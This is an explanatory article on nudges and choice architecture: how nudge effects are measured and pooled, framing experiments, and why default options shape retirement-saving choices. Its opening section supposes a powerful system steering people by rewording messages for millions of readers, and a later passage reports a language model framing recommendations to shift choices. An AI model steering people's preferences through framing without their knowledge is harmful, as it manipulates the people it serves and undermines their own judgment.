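# What the record of nudges and choice architecture shows about how far preferences can be steered

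## What a nudge is and how its effect is measured

A nudge is a change in the presentation of options that predictably alters what people choose, while every option stays open and costs about the same as before. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The United Kingdom later set up a Behavioural Insights Team, often called the Nudge Unit, the White House set up its own team, and researchers have since run hundreds of trials on letters, forms, menus and pension plans. These trials also bear on how far a powerful system could steer people by changing how it presents their options, especially if it can reword a letter for each of several million readers.

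### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any "aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in ...", provided that it forbids nothing and leaves economic incentives much as they were. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) describes choice architecture as the structure of the decision context, including the order of the options, the wording, the effort each option takes, and what happens to people who do nothing. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Thaler drew this distinction on Twitter, writing that "a BAN is not a NUDGE" after Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, described his restriction on large sugary drinks as a nudge.

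Most of the nudges in the trials belong to a few types. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. An employer who enrols new staff in the pension plan automatically but lets them leave has set an opt-out default; under opt-in, staff have to sign up. Sunstein (2014) suggests in *Nudging* that defaults may well be the most effective type. A frame is a choice of words for the same facts, as when a butcher labels mince 90% lean instead of 10% fat. A reminder can be as simple as a text message the day before a doctor's appointment or a court date. With a social-norm message, officials or firms tell people what most others do. For example, British tax officials have written to late payers that nine out of ten people pay on time. A simplified form might be a college-aid application with half the questions for the same aid.

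The line between nudges and incentives is less clear than the line between nudges and bans. Thaler and Sunstein allow a nudge to impose a burden, including the mental effort of noticing it and opting out, as long as the burden is small. In *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, the behavioural scientist Hansen (2016) asks how small it must be. Sunstein counts a five-cent charge for a plastic bag as a nudge, and a five-dollar charge presumably is not one, but no sum in between marks the change. The definition also restricts only "economic" incentives, so on a literal reading the threat of an electric shock would count as a nudge, because a shock doesn't affect people's finances. Hansen therefore follows the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch in extending the restriction to incentives of every kind, including time, trouble and social sanctions.

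His own test is whether a fully rational chooser would ignore the change. Suppose a researcher has $500 to spend on getting 500 people to answer a survey. She can pay each of them a dollar, or give each a ticket in a draw for a $500 tablet. The two offers have the same expected value, so someone who considered only that would treat them alike. If the draw brings in more answers, the increase is the effect of a nudge, because it comes from the form of the reward and not its size.

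Authors disagree most over whether information and persuasion count as nudges. Sunstein includes nutrition labels, health warnings, educational campaigns and GPS directions. Hansen excludes plain facts and reasoned argument, since a rational chooser would respond to those as well, and limits the term to influences that work through habits, biases and the limits of attention. On his view, a doctor who explains the risks of smoking is persuading her patient, but she would be nudging him if she booked him into a clinic unless he objected. Reviewers of the trials draw this line in different places, which affects their averages. Many real messages both inform and nudge. A taxpayer who reads that nine in ten people pay on time has learned a fact, but Mongin and Cozic (2018) point out in *Rethinking nudge* that he may also take it as a warning, which would make his response quite rational. They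 raise a similar doubt about framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, because participants may not see the descriptions as equivalent.

A nudge does not have to be well intended. Thaler and Sunstein argue for nudges that make people better off by their own judgment, a programme they call libertarian paternalism, and most of the debate has been about that programme. But a shopkeeper who puts sweets at a child's eye height is also nudging. Mongin and Cozic read the book as allowing the nudger to be public or private and to pursue any interest. The trials are therefore relevant to steering in general, including steering by someone whose aims the chooser would not share.

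### How a trial isolates the effect

Sunstein notes that some choice architecture is always in place. A form has to list one option first, and something has to happen to the people who never send it back. So a trial of a nudge compares one presentation with another, and its result depends on how good the old one was.

Suppose a tax office wants to know whether the nine-in-ten line gets people to pay. It can run a randomised trial, in which a computer randomly assigns people to get a letter with the line or one without it. With thousands of people in each group, both groups will have nearly equal shares of people who forget, people who are short of money and people who were about to pay anyway. The same is true of traits that nobody thought to record. Any difference in payment larger than chance could plausibly produce must then come from the letter. If the office instead added the line to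 every letter this spring and compared payments with last spring's, changes in wages or tax rates might explain the difference. If it let each local branch choose whether to use the new letter, the keener branches would probably adopt it first, and they may collect more tax whichever letter they send. The trial adds almost nothing to the office's costs, because it is already posting letters.

Analysts have to count everybody in the group to which the computer assigned them, including people who never opened the envelope. People who open tax letters differ from those who don't, so counting only the openers would bring back the differences that random assignment had removed. The result is also a net figure. A rise of two people in a hundred may mean that the new line persuaded two people to pay, or that it persuaded five and irritated three others, who would have paid, into not paying. Nobody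 can tell from the totals alone which happened or whose behaviour changed.

### Points, percentages and Cohen's d

Suppose a firm has 20,000 employees who have not joined its savings plan. Half of them, chosen at random, get the usual invitation, and 2,000 (20%) join. The other half get a reworded invitation, and 2,200 (22%) join. The difference is two percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%, because two is a tenth of twenty. Both figures are correct, but publicity is likely to use the second. The relative figure also depends on which outcome one counts, because the share of employees who stayed out fell from 80% to 78%, a relative drop of only 2.5%.

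Chance still affects the result, even with groups this large. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Researchers can't use percentage points to compare a trial that counts sign-ups with one that measures electricity use, so they use Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. If households use an average of 300 kilowatt-hours a month with a standard deviation of 100, and a nudge lowers the average to 290, the effect has a d of 0.1.

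A yes-or-no outcome needs a conversion first. The odds of joining are the share who join divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is the odds in the nudged group divided by the odds in the other. Then

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

where ln is the natural logarithm and √3/π is about 0.551. The idea behind the formula is that each employee has some inclination to join, stronger in some than in others, and joins if it passes a threshold. Suppose these inclinations follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation, in its basic form, is π/√3. The logarithm of the odds ratio is then the distance by which the nudge shifts the whole curve, and dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives d. In the invented trial the odds are 0.22/0.78, or 0.282, against 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The ratio is 1.128, its logarithm is 0.121, and d comes to about 0.07.

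By the usual rule of thumb, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small, so 0.07 is very small. An effect that size can still matter, because the same two percentage points among ten million people would mean 200,000 more savers.

A given d can stand for quite different numbers of people, though. These three invented results all have the same gap in points:

| Take-up without the nudge | Take-up with it | Difference | Relative increase | Cohen's d |
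|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 100% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 22% | 2 points | 10% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 points | 4% | 0.04 |

The conversion is an approximation that ignores the base rate, which can strongly affect the odds ratio when it is low, according to the documentation of *OR_to_d*, a software function that performs the conversion. Converted back, a d of 0.07 means about three extra people in a hundred take part where half already do, and about one extra person in four hundred where only 2% do.

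In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report that ratios tend to vary less from study to study than differences in points do. Differences in points are easier to understand, so their advice to reviewers is often to average results on a ratio scale and then convert the answer back into points for a stated starting level.

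### What an average of many trials means

A meta-analysis is a statistical combination of results from separate studies. The reviewers express every result on one scale, such as d, and then take a weighted average. In the most common method, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its estimate. Large studies have small standard errors, so they count for more. For example, the savings trial had 10,000 people per group and found a two-point effect. In a second invented trial, with 200 people per group, take-up rose from 20% to 28%. A simple average of the two effects would be five points, but the weighted average is 2.1 points because the large trial has about 55 times the weight of the small one.

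That calculation treats both trials as measurements of a single true effect, but the true effect often varies between settings. A reworded invitation may work well in one firm, do nothing in another and put people off in a third. Real variation of this kind, beyond what chance produces, is called heterogeneity. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, compare it to a sleeping pill that lengthens sleep a little on average, but lengthens it greatly in some cases and shortens it in others, so a buyer who knows only the average can't predict what the pill will do for her.

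Reviewers who expect heterogeneity use a random-effects model, in which true effects vary around an average with a standard deviation called tau. If the average is two points and tau is three, about 95% of true effects lie between roughly minus four and plus eight points. With enough trials, the confidence interval around that average could still be very narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about the average. Deeks and colleagues call it inappropriate to summarize the evidence with the average and its confidence interval alone. They recommend a prediction interval, which gives the spread of true effects and allows for uncertainty in both the average and tau.

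All of this assumes that reviewers have the results, but often they have only those that someone chose to report. Page, Sterne and colleagues warn in *ROB-ME* that this choice may depend on a result's size, its direction, or whether it was statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. Publication bias is the tendency for positive or significant results to be published more often than others.

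Selective publication can inflate an average even when every trial is reported honestly. Suppose the reworded invitation truly adds two percentage points, and many research teams test it with 200 people in each group. In trials that small, the standard error is about four points, so a team needs a rise of roughly eight points for the result to count as significant. Only six or seven teams in a hundred will see a rise that large. If those teams publish and the rest don't, the published trials will show an average rise of about ten points, five times the true effect.

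More trials of the same kind would make the average more precise but no closer to two, because each would be published only if its result was significant. The bias is much smaller in large trials. With 10,000 people per group, any effect above about 1.1 points is significant, so most teams would have something to publish. But a random-effects model, which allows for heterogeneity, gives large trials less weight and small trials more. With tau at five points, the average of the two savings trials rises from 2.1 to 4.2. Deeks and colleagues caution that this model makes the bias worse when small trials were published only because chance inflated their results.

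## When a changed choice shows a changed preference

Even a large trial with no missing results measures only what people chose. In the invented savings trial, the reworded invitation led two more employees in every hundred to sign up. The number of sign-ups would be the same whether those two now value saving more than they did, had wanted to save all along and finally got round to it, or signed a form they will regret.

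### Three meanings of steering

"Steering preferences" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is a changed choice, in which people choose differently while the options are presented in a new way. A randomised comparison of two presentations can show this, and most nudge trials test only this.

A stronger claim is that the change lasts after the presentation has gone. To test this, the firm would randomly send each employee one of the two invitations, wait, and then ask everyone the same question in the same words, with no default. If those who got the reworded invitation still chose to save more often than the others, the change would have lasted. Checking who is still enrolled a year later would not be enough, because employees who never look at the plan again stay in it without making a choice. Even a lasting change might come from habit or something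 the employees learned rather than a new liking for saving.

The strongest claim is that the influence changed what people value on reflection. To support it, a researcher would have to show each employee both invitations, explain what the firm was trying to do, set out the money at stake, allow time to think, and then ask which choice the employee stands by. If the two groups still differed, that would be good evidence of changed values. The evidence would be stronger if they also differed in related decisions, such as how much they save outside the plan, because any single way of asking also frames the choice.

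Values can also change without behaviour changing. A campaign might convince someone that she ought to save, but a tedious form might still keep her from enrolling in a savings plan.

### Revealed and constructed preferences

What we can infer about a preference from a choice depends on what we mean by a preference. Economists have traditionally inferred that a person prefers the option she picks to the others she could have had, an approach called revealed preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out the case for treating choices as rational before arguing against it. The case is that people are generally effective in pursuing their goals, especially when they have incentives and can learn from experience, and that competition favours those who choose well.

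The best argument for the view is probably that people know things about their own lives that observers do not. The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, studied enrolment in a company retirement plan and found that most employees under 30 with salaries below $20,000 seemed to prefer staying out. That might look short-sighted to an outsider who didn't know that the employer's matching contributions became the employee's property only after two years. The groups least keen to enrol tended to leave before then. Across groups defined by pay, age and sex, the preference for enrolling accounted for over 90% of the variation in how many stayed two years.

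Revealed preference can give contradictory results when the same person would choose differently on a differently worded form. She cannot prefer saving to not saving and also prefer the reverse, unless she cares about the wording itself.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a conflict of this kind in 1971. People choosing between two gambles often picked the one with a good chance of a modest prize, yet put a higher cash price on the one with a small chance of a big prize. Later experimenters found the same reversals when they paid out real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation became the constructed-preference view, which holds that people often have no stored ranking and build one when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

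The strongest support for this view comes from how people react when they discover that they have been inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, compare them to a traveller who sees two mountain peaks swap apparent heights as she moves. She knows that at least one impression was wrong because the peaks have true heights, but preferences have no such standard to check against. Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally want their choices not to depend on the wording but are often unsure which of their two answers to give up, which should be easy for someone with a settled preference.

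It is sometimes easy to tell whether a changed choice shows a changed preference. In one problem from Tversky and Kahneman's "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981), 150 students made two decisions together. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, picked by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the risky gain with the sure loss, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed these totals to another 86 people, all of them took the better pair. People clearly preferred more money to less, but the original layout had hidden that preference.

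When people answer two wordings of the same question differently and can see at once which answer was a mistake, the wording has changed their choice but not their preference. If they can't tell which was the mistake, whoever worded the question may be helping to form their preference, and steering a choice becomes hard to distinguish from steering a preference.

### What framing experiments have found

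The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one that had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, so the change in wording was enough to reverse the majority choice.

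Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risks. People treat an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Then saving 200 people is worth 14.1 and saving 600 is worth 24.5. A one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so the certain option wins. Counted as losses, 400 deaths cost 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths costs 16.3, so now the gamble wins. The word "saved" makes people count up from 600 dead, and the word "die" makes them count from nobody dead. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.)

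In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and Sox found a similar effect with medical statistics. They asked 238 patients with chronic conditions other than lung cancer, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In the survival wording, 90 of 100 people live through surgery, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. The mortality wording gave the same outcomes as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

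Among those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people give more weight to cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero than to raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reran the disease problem and twelve other classic effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). The framing effect appeared again, but *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) puts it at between 53% and 67% of its original size.

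Gaines, a political scientist, asked 1,000 Americans a version about COVID-19 rules in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about five points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap may have been small partly because the "saved" version mentioned saving 200 "of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 harder to overlook. Eleven other estimates from 2020 mostly matched or exceeded the 2014 result, but none reached the 1981 figure.

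In Gaines's data, the wording seemed to sway people more when the subject was serious to them. The gap between wordings was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, and six points among those who did not. With so few people in the first group, however, the 20-point gap was not statistically significant.

Another objection is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than the experimenters intended. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this ambiguity causes most of the effect. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe and Leif, two researchers who write the blog Data Colada, reran the problem with more precise wording, and the effect survived.

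In all these experiments, participants answered only once, about imaginary situations. The results show changed choices, but none of the experiments included a later follow-up in which the same people answered a neutrally worded question.

### Framing pay as a loss

Researchers can use pay schemes to test framing with real money at stake. A firm can pay a dollar for each of up to 100 units, or it can offer $100 and deduct a dollar for each unit short of 100. Someone who makes 80 units gets $80 either way, but if people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, they should work harder under the second contract.

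Across 26 experiments that compared contracts of this kind, the loss version raised output by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. Most of that came from laboratory experiments, where the average was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). In field experiments, in settings such as factories and schools, the average was 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07), an interval that rules out all but a very small effect.

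The gap may reflect a real difference between laboratories and workplaces, but publication bias among the small laboratory studies could also explain it. A statistical correction for missing results brings the laboratory average down to 0.02 as well.

In one field experiment, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses before or after the selling period. Dealers who got the money first had to return it if they missed their targets. They seem to have done worse than those paid afterward, although the estimate is imprecise. An earlier version of the paper put the shortfall at 5% of vehicles sold.

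In a laboratory experiment, 268 students counted digits in grids for 25 cents a grid. They worked one round under a gain-framed contract and one under a loss-framed contract, then picked one for a third round. Two-thirds wanted the gain contract and 22% wanted the loss contract. The loss contract had added about 3.5 grids, on a base of about 29, to the output of those who later chose it. It had hardly affected the work of the others, including the two-thirds who wanted the gain contract.

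Framing can still alter choices in a realistic shopping task. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had a language model explain recommendations of hotels and instant coffees to 529 participants. Adding plain facts about sustainability to the explanations left choices essentially unchanged, but framing the same facts raised the share of sustainable choices to 69%, a rise that new information can't easily explain. The researchers measured participants' environmental values only to adjust for them, however, so the study again shows only that choices changed.

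### Inferring preferences when choices depend on the frame

If a choice depends on the frame, observers cannot simply read a preference off it. They can still learn something by comparing two groups, even when each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck show how, on four assumptions:

- What a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person gets is unrelated to what she would choose under either one.
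- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

The data come from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, its new employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the firm enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part.

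By the last assumption, nobody enrols only when enrolment is not the default. So the 49.1% who signed up under opt-in would also have stayed in under opt-out, and they enrol either way. The 14.1% who left under opt-out would not have signed up under opt-in either, and they decline either way. That leaves

85.9% − 49.1% = 36.8%

who are frame-sensitive and go along with whichever default the firm sets. Rounded, the split is 49, 14 and 37.

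The consistent employees make up 63.2% of the total, and the share of them who prefer to enrol is

49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%.

The firm did not assign the defaults at random, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. It is still reasonable, because employees hired before and after the switch were similar in pay, age, sex and race. The figures also show enrollment at only one stage, and many employees who do not sign up at first under opt-in join later.

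### What if some people do the reverse?

An employee who distrusts her employer might reject any default it sets, signing up under opt-in and leaving under opt-out. The calculation would then count people like her as firm enrollers in the opt-in group and firm decliners in the opt-out group, so both counts would be too high.

If 5% of employees are reversers, who choose the opposite of whichever default they are given, the share who enrol under either default falls from 49.1% to 44.1%, and the share who decline under either falls from 14.1% to 9.1%. The share who follow the default must then rise to 41.8% to fit the observed enrolment rates. Reversers cannot exceed 14.1% of employees, because only 14.1% opted out when enrolment was automatic.

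| Do the reverse of the default | Enrol either way | Decline either way | Follow the default | Possible share who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.1% | 14.1% | 36.8% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| 5% | 44.1% | 9.1% | 41.8% | 44.1% to 90.9% |
| 14.1% | 35.0% | 0% | 50.9% | 35.0% to 100% |

The last column gives a range because anywhere from none to all of the people whose choice depends on the default might prefer to enrol. The range widens as reversal becomes more common, but firm enrollers outnumber firm decliners by 35 points in every row, because each reverser is subtracted from both totals.

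Goldin and Reck checked for reversal by dividing employees by pay, age, sex and race. If enrolment had fallen under opt-out in any group, some of its members would have to have chosen the opposite of the default. Enrolment rose in every group. This is a fairly weak test, since enrolment would also rise in a group where 40 people follow the default and five do the opposite, but it makes widespread reversal less likely. Observing the same employees under both defaults would be more direct, but their experience of one could affect how they respond to the other.

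### What the 37% want

The basic calculation can't show whether all, some or none of the frame-sensitive 37% prefer to enrol. People can stay with a default because of the effort of switching, delay or inattention as easily as because they agree with it.

Goldin and Reck add assumptions to estimate what the frame-sensitive employees prefer. If these employees were like the consistent ones, 77.7% of them would prefer to enrol. That is probably too high, because the groups with more frame-sensitive members, especially the lowest paid, were also the groups whose consistent members were less keen on the plan. Matching frame-sensitive employees to consistent ones of the same pay, age, sex and race lowers the estimate to about 71%.

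Another estimate assumes that overriding a default takes some effort, so people do it only when they care enough. An employee who would gain a great deal from the plan signs up, and one who badly needs the cash opts out. Those who follow the default are mostly people who care little about the choice, so their preferences should be more evenly divided. Under this model, the estimated share who prefer to enrol is 56%, with a standard error of nearly five percentage points, which is weak evidence of a majority.

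For the whole workforce, the matching estimate is 75% and the effort-model estimate is 69%. Both fall between the 49% and 86% that the two defaults produced. If the estimates are right, each default left some people with an outcome they did not want.

Employees who would make the same choice under either default may not be choosing what they prefer. An impatient employee might decline under both and regret it later, and the method would count her as preferring not to save. The estimates also assume that each employee whose choice depends on the default has an underlying preference. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who thinks these employees have no preference that should count can stop at the 77.7% figure for the consistent employees, which may be sensible on the constructed-preference view.

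The method also cannot detect a default that changes what people want, because it assumes that preferences do not depend on the frame. Goldin and Reck defend this assumption with evidence that employees did not read the default as advice. If they had, those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically should have moved their contributions towards the new default rate of 3% of pay, and they did not. But the assumption could also fail if an employee came to like saving after watching her balance grow for a year. To find that out, researchers would need to ask the later, neutral question.

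Goldin and Reck also propose a way to learn what some frame-sensitive people want by weakening the frame without changing the options. They illustrate it with an invented company that asks to use its customers' data. Under opt-in 40% of customers agree, and under opt-out 65% do. Three-quarters are therefore consistent, meaning they choose the same thing under both defaults, and 53% of those are willing to share. Suppose simpler privacy controls change the two figures to 45% and 50%. Consistent customers rise from 75% to 95% of the total, but those who agree under both defaults rise only from 40% to 45%, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data. Under the original opt-out default, the company had counted most of these customers as willing when they were not.

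A firm could do something similar for its retirement plan by randomly giving some employees a shorter form. The result would apply only to employees whose choices became consistent because of the shorter form. Goldin and Reck also suggest offering financial counselling, but this is a riskier way to measure preferences because a persuasive counsellor might change what employees want.

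## Default options and why people keep them

The retirement plan that Goldin and Reck analysed is also the setting of the best-known study of defaults, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea. Among people with three to fifteen months in the job, 37% of those hired before automatic enrolment were saving in the plan, against 86% of those hired after it began, according to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. (Goldin and Reck's opt-in figure of 49% is higher, most likely because they counted the opt-in employees after a longer time in the job. It is a coincidence that 37% was also their estimate of the frame-sensitive share.)

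The default also affected how much people saved and where the money went. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees were still putting the default 3% of pay into the default investment.

Another employer, which already enrolled its staff automatically, raised the default contribution from 3% of pay to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the employer's full matching contribution. Employees therefore had a good reason to choose 6% under either default. Among those with 15 to 24 months' service, the share saving 6% was 24% under the old default and 49% under the new one, while the share saving 3% fell from 28% to 4%. The lower default had apparently kept many people from collecting the full match.

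At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months in the job, but the effect shrank to 31 to 34 points by three years.

### How large default effects are

Defaults also influence choices outside pension plans. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people and choices about health, shopping and the environment as well as money. The average effect size (d) was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. Other meta-analyses had found effects of 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges, 0.32 for messages about neighbours' energy use and 0.31 for the framing of risky choices.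 These subjects are too different to compare closely, but the gap helps explain why defaults are known as the strongest nudge.

Effects vary widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the intended direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The width of the confidence interval suggests that true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, so 95% of them would lie between about −0.5 and 1.8. Szaszi and colleagues report that even a single default experiment, run on 11 groups of participants, gave effects from about 0.2 to 0.9.

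Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects for consumer purchases and smaller ones for environmental choices, but most of the variation remained after they accounted for this difference. Their checks for unpublished studies suggested that if any results were missing, they were large effects. They acknowledge that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

### When it is worth switching

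Both the large effects and the variation could arise if people leave a default when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort of switching. That effort includes finding the form, working out what to put on it and filling it in. Goldin and Reck's effort model uses the same rule.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and switching costs each of them the equivalent of $250 in time and trouble. The plan is worth a lot to some of them, and others badly need the cash now:

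| Value of being in the plan rather than out of it | Employees | Under opt-in | Under opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 200 | Sign up | Stay in |
| $100 | 350 | Stay out | Stay in |
| −$100 | 300 | Stay out | Stay in |
| −$1,000 | 150 | Stay out | Leave |

Enrolment is 20% under opt-in and 85% under opt-out, although each employee's preferences are the same in both cases. None of the 650 employees who follow the default would gain more than $100 by switching, and the other 350 get what they want either way. If a shorter form cut the cost of switching to $50, everyone who preferred the other option would switch, and 55% would enrol under either default.

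Real preferences are less neatly grouped. If the plan's value to employees follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $400, a $250 switching cost keeps 47% of them at whichever default they get. If they care more about the plan, and the standard deviation is $2,000, the same cost keeps only 10%. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate along these lines that people may have weaker preferences about consumer goods than about the environment.

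The $250 figure comes from the economist Taha Choukhmane's model of saving over a working life, which *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) summarises. In the model's main case, the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar saved, but workers earn the right to keep that money only gradually over two years, and they can't withdraw their savings while employed. New hires, many of whom will soon leave, therefore gain little by joining at once. A cost of $250 is enough to keep them out under opt-in and in under opt-out. As the employer's money becomes theirs to keep, those who started outside the plan gradually join.

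### Putting it off

A small switching cost can keep people in a default, even when they would gain more by leaving, if they keep postponing the switch. Economists call someone present-biased if she gives extra weight to whatever happens today. Suppose an employee counts anything later at 70% of its value, switching costs her $250, and each month of delay loses her $50. Switching today feels like a cost of $250, while waiting until next month feels like 0.7 × ($250 + $50), or $210, so she waits. If she doesn't foresee that she will make the same calculation next month, she can keep waiting for a year and lose $600. Someone who gave all dates equal weight would compare $250 with $300 and switch today.

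People do postpone saving. In a 2001 survey that Beshears and colleagues ran at a large American employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did.

A firm can test whether procrastination keeps people in a default by requiring everyone to choose. One large employer required new staff to state a saving rate by a deadline, and later switched to opt-in enrolment. After three months in the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher among staff who had faced the deadline. Staff hired under opt-in took two and a half years to catch up. Because they eventually made the same choice, procrastination is the more natural explanation for the gap, though the deadline may also have led staff to think the firm considered saving important.

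### A default against a cash incentive

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) compared the effect of a default with that of a financial incentive. The researchers worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which was introducing a savings account for its staff. They randomly assigned each of 949 employees a default contribution of either nothing or 5% of salary, and an employer match of nothing, 25% or 50%, payable after six months to those who had not withdrawn their savings. Employees could change their contribution to any rate up to 10% by visiting, phoning, emailing or texting the human resources department.

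After two months, these shares of employees were contributing:

| Employer match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Overall, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% match. The researchers estimate that Roshan would have had to spend about $88 per employee on matching to reach the participation that the 5% default achieved without a match.

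As the switching rule predicts, the default mattered less when employees had more to gain by leaving it. It also had less effect on the amount saved than on the number of savers. Under the 50% match, the default raised the average contribution by only 0.6% of salary, which could easily be due to chance. Most employees who signed up by choice picked the maximum of 10%, while many of those enrolled by default stayed at 5%.

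About four in ten employees with a 50% match and a default of zero still contributed nothing. At the median salary of about $5,400 a year, such an employee gave up as much as $135. That seems a lot to lose by not sending a text message, although some employees who kept their default said they could not afford to save.

Only 6 of 224 employees changed their contribution rate after the researchers texted them their current rate and the number to call, so forgetting was not the main reason people kept their rate. Offering a telephone consultation worked better. Of the 469 employees offered one, 54 (11.5%) switched, and 47 of those had asked the adviser to work out how much they would save at different rates. People who asked for the calculation may have been keener to switch anyway, but the pattern suggests that thinking the decision through took more effort than reporting it.

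To measure present bias, the researchers had employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees near the most present-biased end of the range were modestly more likely to have kept their default than those near the other end, by about nine percentage points. Even the consultation did not lead most people to change their rate. Some had already moved to the rate they wanted, and others may have been content with their default.

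### The default as a recommendation

An employee who is unsure what to do may take the default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought that this, along with inertia, explained their results. Goldin and Reck found no sign that employees had treated the 3% saving rate as advice, but employees could have trusted the firm's choice of investment without trusting its choice of rate. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) list several further mechanisms in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, including that a default may suggest what most people do.

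Researchers can test for implied advice by changing who sets the default and why. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Roshan told its staff that a lottery had decided their default, which left little reason to read it as a recommendation. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5% that the default might have seemed to recommend, and when the researchers asked people why they had kept their default, nobody mentioned the employer. The default still added 40 points, so defaults can have large effects without implying advice.

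Advice may matter more in other settings. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters read descriptions of the experiments in their meta-analysis and rate how strongly each default suggested a recommendation, from zero to two. Each extra point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in the default's effect size (d). Ratings of how much effort a default saved did not predict its effect, but few of the experiments varied how hard it was to leave the default. The raters were also guessing at what participants thought, so this is weaker evidence than the lottery.

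### The default as a starting point

A default can also change how people judge the options. If a person treats the default as something she already has, giving it up feels like a loss.

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested whether defaults affect which light bulbs people choose. They asked 190 adults to imagine that a contractor had fitted their home with 18 bulbs and was offering to swap them with no labour charge. A set of incandescent bulbs cost $9, and a set of efficient fluorescent ones cost $54. The share choosing incandescent was 20% when the fluorescent bulbs were already in place and 44% when the incandescent bulbs were.

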